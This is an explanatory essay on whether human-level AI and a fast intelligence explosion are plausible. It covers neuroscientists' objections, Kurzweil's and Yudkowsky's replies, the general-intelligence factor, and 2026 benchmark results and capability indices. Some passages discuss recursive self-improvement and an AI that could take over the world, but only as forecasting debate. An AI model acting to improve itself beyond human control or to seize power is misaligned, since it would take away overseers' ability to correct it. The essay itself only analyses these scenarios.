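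Paul Allen and Mark Greaves said that neuroscientists had only begun to understand human cognition, so reaching a full understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in progress. But discoveries about the brain come irregularly. Their examples included long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after heavy use) and the arrangement of the cortex in columns. They saw no exponential trend in such findings and thought each one made the remaining task look bigger, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The Dish quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

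Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves compared it to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. A scan of every neuron would likewise leave out how the neurons behave.

Allen and Greaves gave the least attention to building an equivalent from scratch, but this route turned out to be the important one. To them, AI research seemed far from achieving it, did not appear to be improving exponentially, and was subject to the same brake. They did not claim that AI could come only from brain science, so their conclusion depended on all three routes remaining out of reach.

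The brake also doesn't set a date by itself. If each new level of detail in the brain takes twice as much work to understand as the one before, but the output of neuroscience doubles every ten years, researchers would get through about one level per decade indefinitely. Whether they finish by 2045 depends on how many levels there are, which nobody knows. AI Impacts similarly objected that slow progress and a long way to go do not together imply missing a particular deadline. Allen and Greaves were fairly careful about this. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading notes, they suppose that such a singularity "might one day occur", but expect it to take a very long time.

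### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine later that month. He objected most strongly to the idea that evolution had separately shaped every circuit in the brain, because the genome does not hold enough information to specify them all. It has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which concern the brain. A brain has on the order of a hundred trillion connections, so most of its structure must come from repeating a limited number of patterns and then learning.

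He also denied that software was standing still. He cited a report to the US president on a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. And he pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had taken much of its knowledge from 200 million pages of text, so programmers had not needed to enter each fact.

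The genome argument shows that the plan for growing a brain is fairly short, but a short plan can still be very hard to understand or to find. The rules of the Game of Life fit in two sentences, yet nobody can predict gliders just by reading them. The benchmark is weaker evidence, since it measures how fast computers solve a problem that people had already defined exactly. Kurzweil expected brain research to guide AI, so he and his critics disagreed less about the route than about how long it would take.

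Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that understanding was unnecessary, because people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He put his hopes in scanning technology. He was right that builders could do without understanding, but scanning has not produced a humanlike AI, and the neuroscientists had good reasons to expect trouble with scanning.

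### Horgan, Edelman and the neural code

The science journalist John Horgan had set out the neuroscientists' side in 2008 in "The Consciousness Conundrum", an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He made much the same case in a later *Scientific American* blog post, "Artificial brains are imminent...not!", which works through a calculation popular with enthusiasts. A brain has about 100 billion cells, each linked to as many as 100,000 others. If each connection handles one signal per second, the brain performs at least a quadrillion operations per second, which computers were about to match.

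Horgan objected that nobody knew whether those signals were the right thing to count. The brain might process information at many levels above and below the single neuron, and it might use several "neural codes" that change with experience. Without knowing the code, a modeller cannot tell what to include in a simulation. Horgan considered Dharmendra Modha's simulation at IBM, which had about as many neurons as a cat's brain, and the more detailed Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram led in Lausanne. Markram dismissed Modha's simulation as less complex than an ant's brain. Neither simulation had senses or muscles, and both produced activity like that of a brain asleep or in an epileptic seizure. Horgan compared them to the aeroplanes that Melanesian cargo cults built from palm fronds after the Second World War.

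Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who had turned from immunology to the brain, was among the neuroscientists in Horgan's 2008 article. He objected to comparing the brain to a computer at all. In his theory of "neural Darwinism", experience selects among groups of neurons as each nervous system develops, so every brain is different. The Independent's *What's the matter with mind?*, a review of one of his books, reports his warning that the brain is more like a jungle than a computer, and applies it to neural networks too.

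Edelman thought an artificial mind was possible and was trying to build one, an aim he discussed in a 2009 interview with Kruglinski, *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*. He described his "brain-based devices" for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections. These were robots controlled by a simulated nervous system with realistic anatomy. His group never wrote a program telling the robot what to do. He thought this made the work radically different from that of AI practitioners (the "artificial intelligentsia", as he called them), who controlled their robots with logical programs.

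Edelman was partly right, since deep learning also lets experience shape a large network of connections, but its developers did not need realistic anatomy. The differences between individual brains were less of an obstacle than he and Horgan suggested. They make a brain very hard to copy, because no standard wiring diagram exists, but training a network does not require one. Two networks that start from different random weights finish with different weights and can still be about equally good at the same task. What to include in a simulation also mattered less once developers stopped trying to simulate a brain and measured only how well the network performed its task.

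### A late arrival or a slow climb

Nearly all of these arguments were about when human-level AI would arrive. Someone could accept them all, expect no such AI before 2100, and still think it would improve itself very quickly once it existed. Likewise, an early arrival would not show that takeoff would be fast.

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti of the University of Messina came closer to an argument about speed in "The Slowdown Hypothesis" (2012). They found none of the philosophical objections to AI compelling, but they doubted that surpassing human intelligence would be fairly easy once AI had reached it. They thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI suggested that progress was slowing as researchers got nearer to humanlike systems.

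Yudkowsky replied in a commentary printed with Plebe and Perconti's chapter. He repeated his point about hominid evolution and added a comparison with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows exponentially if each neutron produces 1.0006 new ones on average and nothing absorbs the surplus. He said that AI that designs AI would have a similar feedback loop, and that they had left it out.

That was a fair criticism of a forecast drawn from research done only by humans. But the reactor comparison does not show how quickly AI would improve. If each neutron produces an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, the number doubles about every 1,155 generations. This takes very little time in a reactor because neutron generations are short, but a generation of AI systems has so far taken months of experiments and training. The comparison with evolution supports Yudkowsky in a way he did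 not stress. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, so the growing difficulty of understanding brains need not slow every process that produces minds.

Deep learning then went against the trend that Plebe and Perconti had described. In 2020 they made a different proposal, that intelligence might spread through many specialised systems and smart devices until it became a "broken intelligence" that nobody owns or uses. They thought this more likely than a single superintelligence.

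### How much deep learning took from the brain

Some neuroscientists say that their field made deep learning possible. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, credits neuroscience with a large part of deep learning's advances. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites two examples, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and convolutional networks, which check every part of an image for the same small pattern, somewhat as the visual cortex does. It argues that a large research effort in "NeuroAI" would find the remaining ingredients of intelligence and bring about the next revolution in AI.

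AI did take ideas from neuroscience, but they were mostly old and general. The most important is that a network can store what it learns in the strength of its connections, an idea Good was already using in 1965. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists several more, then describes how AI developers moved away from the brain. A decade ago, they expected to handle language with recurrent networks, whose internal state carries over from one moment to the next as a brain's does. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, which has no recurrent connections and is the design behind today's language models.

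A transformer relies on an operation called attention. For each word i, the network computes a "query" vector qᵢ, a "key" vector kᵢ and a "value" vector vᵢ, each a list of d numbers. It then decides how much word i should draw on word j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The new representation of word i is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers. In "The cat that chased the dogs was tired", a trained network could use a large weight between "was" and "cat" to identify which animal was tired. The operation multiplies one pattern of activity by another, whereas most operations in neural networks multiply activity by stored connection strengths. The Transmitter says this operation is awkward, at best, to carry out with neurons and bears little relation to what psychologists mean by attention. Transformers also have no internal sense of time, and they receive word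 order as a label attached to each word.

*Brain-AI convergence*, published in 2026, sees more resemblance. It finds four parallels between AI and the brain, two of them specific to transformers and the neocortex: layered processing based on attention, and the use of attention to adapt to new tasks. If these parallels hold, neuroscientists may learn something from them, but they would show that engineers had arrived at a similar solution, not that they had needed to study the brain to find it. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, quotes the cognitive scientist Sam Gershman, who wrote in 2024 that the problem to be solved will always constrain algorithms more strongly than the brain does. Murray adds cases where ideas travelled from engineering to neuroscience, such as the Kalman filter, a method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In computer vision, networks used to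 become more like the primate visual system as their accuracy improved, but on three benchmarks this resemblance has levelled off, and in some cases declined, as accuracy reached or passed human levels.

Even advocates of brain research concede that it has had little recent influence on AI. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) says that the flow of ideas into AI has diminished and that a race for more computing power and data has replaced it. This counts against Allen and Greaves's argument about the branch they treated most briefly. Developers built systems with many human abilities without first understanding the brain. The brake applies when people must understand a thing before they can build it, and training removed much of that need.

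### Tests that were meant to be hard

A sceptic could reply that such systems only look capable because they have seen many similar examples. François Chollet devised the ARC puzzles in 2019 with this worry in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorised facts help little. A leading model scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition, in May 2025, and by July 2026 the best score was above 90 per cent.

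ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive worlds that a player has to work out by acting in them. People can solve all of these worlds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to the foundation's posts on those models.

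Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, but that reflects a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test, rather than a further advance. The foundation got 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, and treats that as the like-for-like figure. The harness behind the higher score uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an artificial general intelligence.

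FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. As the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in this tier, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors cannot explain much of the rise. Even if they had made 42 per cent of the original tier impossible to solve, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

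High scores on puzzles and mathematics don't show that a machine can do everything people can, and developers can train models on tasks that resemble a well-known test. Allen and Greaves's deadline of 2045 is also still a long way off. But someone who held their view in 2011 had no reason to expect scores like these by 2026, and should have been very surprised by them.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

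Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), said he was surprised. He had never thought AI impossible, since he held that a brain is a physical thing and that a computer could in principle do what it does. But he had written that he did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything with a far simpler architecture than a human brain. He had spoken about the singularity, as a doubter, at a conference at Stanford in 2006. In an interview from this period, excerpted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he said that real success within a few decades would have made him fear "that our minds and souls were not deep". He was glad that AI still had a very long way to go, and saw his apparent pessimism about it as a kind of optimism about people.

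Hofstadter's confidence had been weakening in private for years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. A program that composed passable imitations of Chopin troubled him more. In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, writes that he told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified", though he still strongly doubted Kurzweil's forecasts at the time.

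ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Hofstadter's mind. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said it was "a very traumatic experience" to have some of his core beliefs start to collapse. He said the human mind was not as mysterious and impenetrably complex as he had imagined when he wrote his books. He now thought AI might soon leave humanity behind and become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". This terrified him, and he said he thought about it practically every day.

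He was particularly surprised that deep thinking could come out of a language model, where signals pass through the layers in one direction only. He added that this just showed he was naive. The model does have a loop of a kind, because it adds each word it produces to its own input before choosing the next, rather as a person might think by writing notes and rereading them. This is still much simpler than the feedback in a brain, and simpler than he had thought a mind would need.

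Hofstadter's case is useful because he had committed beforehand to a claim about architecture and gave it up when the evidence went against it. His reaction doesn't measure what the models can do, however. Mitchell, who knows his arguments as well as anyone, saw the same systems and remained unconvinced that they were intelligent.

### What brains can still do that models cannot

The best version of the objection in 2026 is that brains have some particular ability that current systems lack. It no longer depends on the claim that developers must understand the brain before they can build anything capable. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) identifies that ability as learning. Emmanuel Dupoux is a cognitive scientist, but Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik are leading figures in machine learning and computer vision, so the argument no longer comes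 only from outside the field.

Children learn and act from birth, and they choose when to watch, when to try something and when to ask. Dupoux and colleagues write that a deployed AI model learns "essentially nothing", because its weights stay fixed. They say learning is outsourced to engineers, who have to collect new data and adapt the model or build another when the world changes or the model meets something its training did not cover. More training data would not solve this, they argue, because real life keeps producing rare cases and keeps changing.

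They divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observation, as infants do between six and twelve months of age, when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language and worse with foreign ones. System B learns by action, as infants do when they roll and crawl before they walk. It is hard to tell causes from correlations by observation alone, and learning by action often takes an enormous number of attempts. They propose a controller, System M, to switch between the two and choose what to learn from. An outer process modelled on evolution would tune the controller and the starting state of both systems, and an inner process would correspond to one lifetime of learning.

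*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* gives a different list of what is missing, including episodic memory (the ability to store and recall particular events) and actions that ground a model's concepts in the real world. LeCun drew the most drastic conclusion in September 2026, when he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

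The evidence for all this comes from developmental psychology and experience with deployed systems. It is strong on the narrow point that weights do not change in ordinary use. Suppose a hospital gives a model a clerical job and then changes its forms. A new employee would learn the change within days and remember it, but the model needs the new instructions in its input every time, or further training. Further training can also damage what the model already knows, as Gupta and colleagues' repeated edits did. It is also well established that models need far more data than children do to learn a language.

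A deployed model can pick up a rule from a few examples in its input and apply it straight away, with no change to its weights, so the claim that deployed models learn nothing is too strong if it covers what they do within a single task. The ARC puzzles test this ability, and ARC-AGI-3 also requires a player to learn by acting. Much of the gap between Astra's two scores seems to come from how the software managed the model's record of what it had seen and done. A critic can say that engineers had to supply a memory the model lacks, and a defender can answer that they did so with fairly ordinary software and no new science of the brain. Neither argument settles whether notes and records can replace real learning over months of varied work.

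The missing ability also affects how fast AI could improve AI. A laboratory can use one model's failures to train the next, so models improve with each training run, but a deployed model doesn't change. If someone builds a model that learns safely while deployed, thousands of copies might be able to pool what they learn each day, and the wait for the next training run would matter much less.

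## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

Anyone who says that current models lack one particular ability, such as learning on the job, treats intelligence as having separable parts. Hanson objected to fast takeoff on this basis, arguing that if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, no single discovery will improve all of them, and an AI would have to improve itself one skill at a time. Yudkowsky replied that people are good at many things evolution never prepared them for, so something general must underlie human ability.

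Their argument involves three claims that people often conflate: that scores on tests of human ability share a common factor, that the brain consists of many specialised modules shaped by evolution, and that a single learning method can acquire most skills. All three could be true at once, and they have different implications for how fast self-improvement would be.

### The common factor, the modules and the learner

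In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed a single underlying variable, g, for "general intelligence". Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the pattern holds across many populations and sets of tests. One weighted sum of the scores, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people.

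This factor need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed as much in 1916. Suppose the mind has a thousand small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then have about half their abilities in common, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

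(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at r = 0.5, the first factor explains 55 per cent of the variance. That is well within the human range, although Thomson's imaginary mind has no general ability. Also, g describes only how people differ. If everyone had an equally good memory, memory would contribute nothing to g, however much people relied on it.

The idea of specialised modules comes from evolutionary psychology. Its best-known advocates, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate inherited tools for jobs such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. A brain like this could still produce a common factor, because something like good nutrition might improve every tool a little.

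A mind could learn all its skills by a single method, and those skills could still be quite separate. The same brain can learn chess and Portuguese, but studying chess doesn't improve a person's Portuguese.

For self-improvement, the important question is how many abilities one change can improve. Suppose AI research takes ten skills, each for a tenth of the time. Making one skill ten times faster speeds up the whole job by only about 10 per cent, whereas a better learning method might improve all ten. A general factor doesn't guarantee that any change will have such broad effects. In Thomson's model, a general factor describes the scores well, yet raising one of the thousand small abilities adds almost nothing to anyone's total.

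### Hanson's many parts

Hanson parodied the argument for fast recursive self-improvement in "The Betterness Explosion", a blog post of June 2011. He imagined someone discovering a grand theory of "betterness" and using it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person could take over the world. Nobody expects such a theory to exist, because "better" covers many different things that people happen to want, and Hanson thought "intelligence" was a similar kind of word. In a 2014 post he described intelligence as the name people give to being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He therefore expected minds to improve through many small gains in their parts and, above all, in what they know.

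The parody is a fair warning against inferring a single cause from a single word, but one word can cover many things that do share causes. No one theory explains the health of hearts, lungs and teeth, for example, yet clean water and better food improved much of it at once. Whether mental skills share causes in this way is a factual question that the parody leaves open.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote the popular version of the objection, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI," in 2017. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for instance, can remember where it hid thousands of nuts. His argument is a good reason not to rank all minds on one scale, but it is little comfort about AI, because humans control what happens to the forests where squirrels live despite being worse at remembering where nuts are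 hidden.

### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson started from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, only a few hundred thousand generations. They share about 95 per cent of their genetic material, according to MIRI's 2017 reply to Chollet, and their brains have mostly the same parts, though a human brain is about three times as large. Yet only humans have walked on the Moon. If human ability consisted of thousands of separately evolved skills, evolution would hardly have had time to improve them all. It seems more likely that a fairly small number of changes improved performance on nearly everything, including physics and programming, which our ancestors never practised.

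This is good evidence that large general gains are possible, but weaker evidence about how fast an AI would improve. Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on culture, so a small change could bring an enormous gain in those things. AI developers, by contrast, work on useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

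Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on the forum LessWrong, regards the human brain as a standard primate brain scaled up about threefold. He thinks people became powerful mostly because language and culture let them accumulate what others had learned. If he is right, a language model trained on the writing of millions of people has already had much of this benefit and cannot get the same jump again.

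Yudkowsky also inferred that the human range is narrow. The gap between a dull person and Einstein is small compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and either of them, so he argued that an AI should pass quickly from one to the other. The evidence from games is mixed. Chess programs took thirty years to get from their first win against a human in a tournament game, in 1967, to Deep Blue's victory over the world champion. Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating the best professionals in a few years.

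### Yudkowsky's modular brain

Yudkowsky himself initially pictured the brain as modular, and his 2002 paper drew on evolutionary psychology. He still held something like this view in 2017, when he wrote in his reply to Chollet that human visual cortex probably contains a large amount of inherited complexity that makes it better at vision than generic cortex would be. He also supposed that people differ from other primates by "whole complex adaptations", which is slightly at odds with the idea that only a few changes separate them.

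Yudkowsky could believe both that the mind is made of modules and that takeoff could be fast, because he thought an AI might build new modules for itself. In 2002 he imagined one such module, a sense organ for code. Hanson started from a rather similar picture of the mind but reached the opposite conclusion, because he expected many people and firms to build the parts gradually.

Cannell argues that the modular view has held up poorly. He sees it as one of several beliefs that supported each other in Yudkowsky's early thinking, along with the belief that brains are inefficient and the expectation of rapid takeoff. The rival view is that the cortex runs much the same learning process everywhere, and that each region specialises through the signals it receives. Evidence for this comes from experiments around 2000 in which Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn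 ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed many of the responses of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less sharply than normal. Its layout was also less orderly than that of real visual cortex, so inheritance probably contributes something too.

Engineers can get both vision and language from deep learning without designing a module for each. This can't settle how brains work, but it makes the modular brain a poor guide to what building an AI requires.

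### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, made a similar objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning it exists only in relation to a body, an environment, a culture and a set of problems. A human brain placed in an octopus might never learn to control eight arms, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire normal language. He also argued that a better brain has limited effect by itself, since people with extremely high IQs don't run the world or solve all its problems. He compared improving an AI's brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

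Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads, so no method can predict it better than chance.

Yudkowsky replied that the real world has far more order than this, and that some methods exploit the order more widely than others. His example was Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely at the outset. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

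(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about two-thirds. A predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it adapts to other coins too. A person is more general still, because a person would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while Laplace's rule would stay close to one-half. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and a method can be very general without being the best in every conceivable universe. This seems to decisively answer the argument from the theorem.

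Yudkowsky's answer about people with high IQs was that all humans are like cars of the same make and model, with minor differences in size and ornament. Suppose a new mental faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, and natural selection can hardly build anything from such a rare combination. So even the most gifted people don't have whole faculties that others lack, and the range of human talent doesn't show how far ability can go. Likewise, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee don't show that rockets are impossible. This also limits what we can learn about AI from g, which measures variation among minds of nearly the same design.

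Chollet had a stronger argument when he said that a mind needs experience of its situation. Yudkowsky agreed that it needs some, but replied that it might not need much, and that an AI might master an octopus's body in three days. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human players in only three days. But AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, could practise easily under exact rules.

Chollet finally argued that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that a superhuman AI would be just one more contributor. In response, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. The game suggests that people pool their intelligence inefficiently. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so the game shows what one strong mind can do after a civilisation has taught it.

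Yudkowsky was startled by Chollet's view that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but used ordinary computers, might make progress 50 times faster. Nobody has measured anything like this, but even his guess implies that factors other than thinking speed would reduce the gain by a factor of 20.

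### One system for many tasks

Chollet's description of the technology is the most dated part of his essay. In 2017 he wrote, accurately at the time, that AIs were specialised in extremely narrow tasks, like playing Go or sorting images into known categories.

Computer vision researchers used to build a different kind of model for each job, such as detecting objects or judging depth. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks covering 34 visual abilities, from reading charts to finding organs in scans. GPT-6 Astra, which also writes code and does research mathematics, beat the specialised model used for comparison at detecting objects, by 89.1 to 78.4. It also scored higher at segmentation, which means marking exactly which pixels belong to an object, by 81.3 to 77.0.

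Researchers first designed transformers to translate text, but transformers now also handle images, sound and code, once software has turned each into a sequence of numerical pieces. This strongly supports the claim that one learning method can acquire most skills, although AI companies don't publish every detail of their models and some systems call on outside tools. Each skill may still need its own data and training, just as a person needs separate lessons for chess and Portuguese.

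### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, as people do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings is 0.73, where 1 would be complete agreement. Correlations are nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks in the same subject.

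The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this pattern into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Their problem was that old and new models rarely take the same tests. An early language model would score zero on research mathematics, and a recent one would get nearly everything right on an early test, so neither result says much. They therefore estimated the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the formula

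score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent.

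The software starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. It can compare two models that have no test in common, provided that other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the data equally well, so they fixed one benchmark as a reference point. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark results.

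One number per model fits benchmark scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average. Estimated capability also closely tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, as measured by the research organisation METR. But Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a test of fixing software and worse on a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

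### What the fit does not show

Much of the correlation between benchmarks arises because later AI models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, since their developers had more compute, more data and better methods. In the same way, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with results for models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other that covers a similar period.

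Krakauer's analysis gives some idea of how much the choice of models matters. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than among people. When he split a similar set of results by period, the share was 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 on. The later group contained only four models, so the fall may be due to chance. He also notes that people are a natural population, whereas each AI model is an attempt to improve on the last, and its developers know which tests will be used.

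Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a larger and more recent set of benchmarks and finds that the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker component distinguishes models that are good at long tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from other models. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as a description of Claude.

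The size of a step on the index also depends on the formula, as Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. This matters when looking for a takeoff in the data. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards, but a different S-shaped curve could have changed that ratio. When they tried the method on simulated data without any acceleration, they still found an acceleration 38 per cent of the time.

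### High and low scores in one system

A single number per model can also hide large differences between tasks. The scores below come from Rasheed and colleagues. The benchmarks' makers reported the human scores, and the comparison model is either a specialised model or the best earlier general one.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
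| Mathematics problems with images | 92.5 | 78.7 | – |
| Questions about medical images | 86.0 | 45.5 | 81.5 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | – | 75.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

Astra could often find and outline cell nuclei on pathology slides, but it struggled to tell the types apart. This looks more like a lack of expertise than an inability to see the detail. The other five systems did no better, with scores from 14.1 to 23.1. All six also did poorly on tasks that required exact measurement. When reconstructing a three-dimensional scene, the best of them had about 2.3 times the error of the specialised model.

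These results don't contradict the common factor. Astra had the best score of the six systems on 32 of the 34 abilities, including microscopy. A common factor means that a model that is better than other models at one thing is usually better at other things too, even if it isn't equally good at all of them.

Other 2026 models are uneven too. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), an August survey, reports that no model led in every category. It lists Claude Opus 5 with a perfect 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, by Anthropic's own grading, yet the model solved less than a third of ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0 per cent on a test of repairing large software projects, 15.4 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol was stronger on long command-line tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top model read analogue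 clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for people. Robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to figures from the same index cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

Sometimes a model has an ability in one format and lacks it in another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) confirmed a general factor across 156 models. It then tested ten of them on a game in which a player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes without reason. The models had a record of all their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description with no new information. Eleven human volunteers with the same record averaged about 0.98. Newer models would probably do better, but gaps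 like this are hard to predict from a general score.

A single number works worst for comparing people with machines, because their patterns of strengths differ. Most people find the early ARC puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore uses four abilities instead of one. It puts the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge, but below human experts on abstract puzzles. These estimates are shaky because the researchers had only 6 per cent of the possible scores and had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with such assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

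### Whether general learning means fast improvement

The best-supported claim is that one learning method can acquire most of the skills that researchers have tried to teach it. Test scores also share a common factor, in both machines and people, but this does not show what causes it. Specialised modules may well exist in human brains, but AI developers have not needed to copy them.

Hanson was therefore wrong if he meant that no general advance could improve many skills at once, because the transformer did. He may still be right that improvement mostly takes many separate efforts. The Claudiness essay describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent,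 and models improve at all of them together because customers want them all and developers pay for the work.

There is some evidence for both the deep and the contingent explanations. Early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at one language task after another, which suggests the deep explanation. Claude's weakness at advanced mathematics when Anthropic was concentrating on coding suggests the contingent one, as does the money that companies spend on training tasks for particular industries. A new test of a truly unusual skill would help to distinguish the two, but outsiders can't easily tell which skills are unusual because they don't know what the models saw in training.

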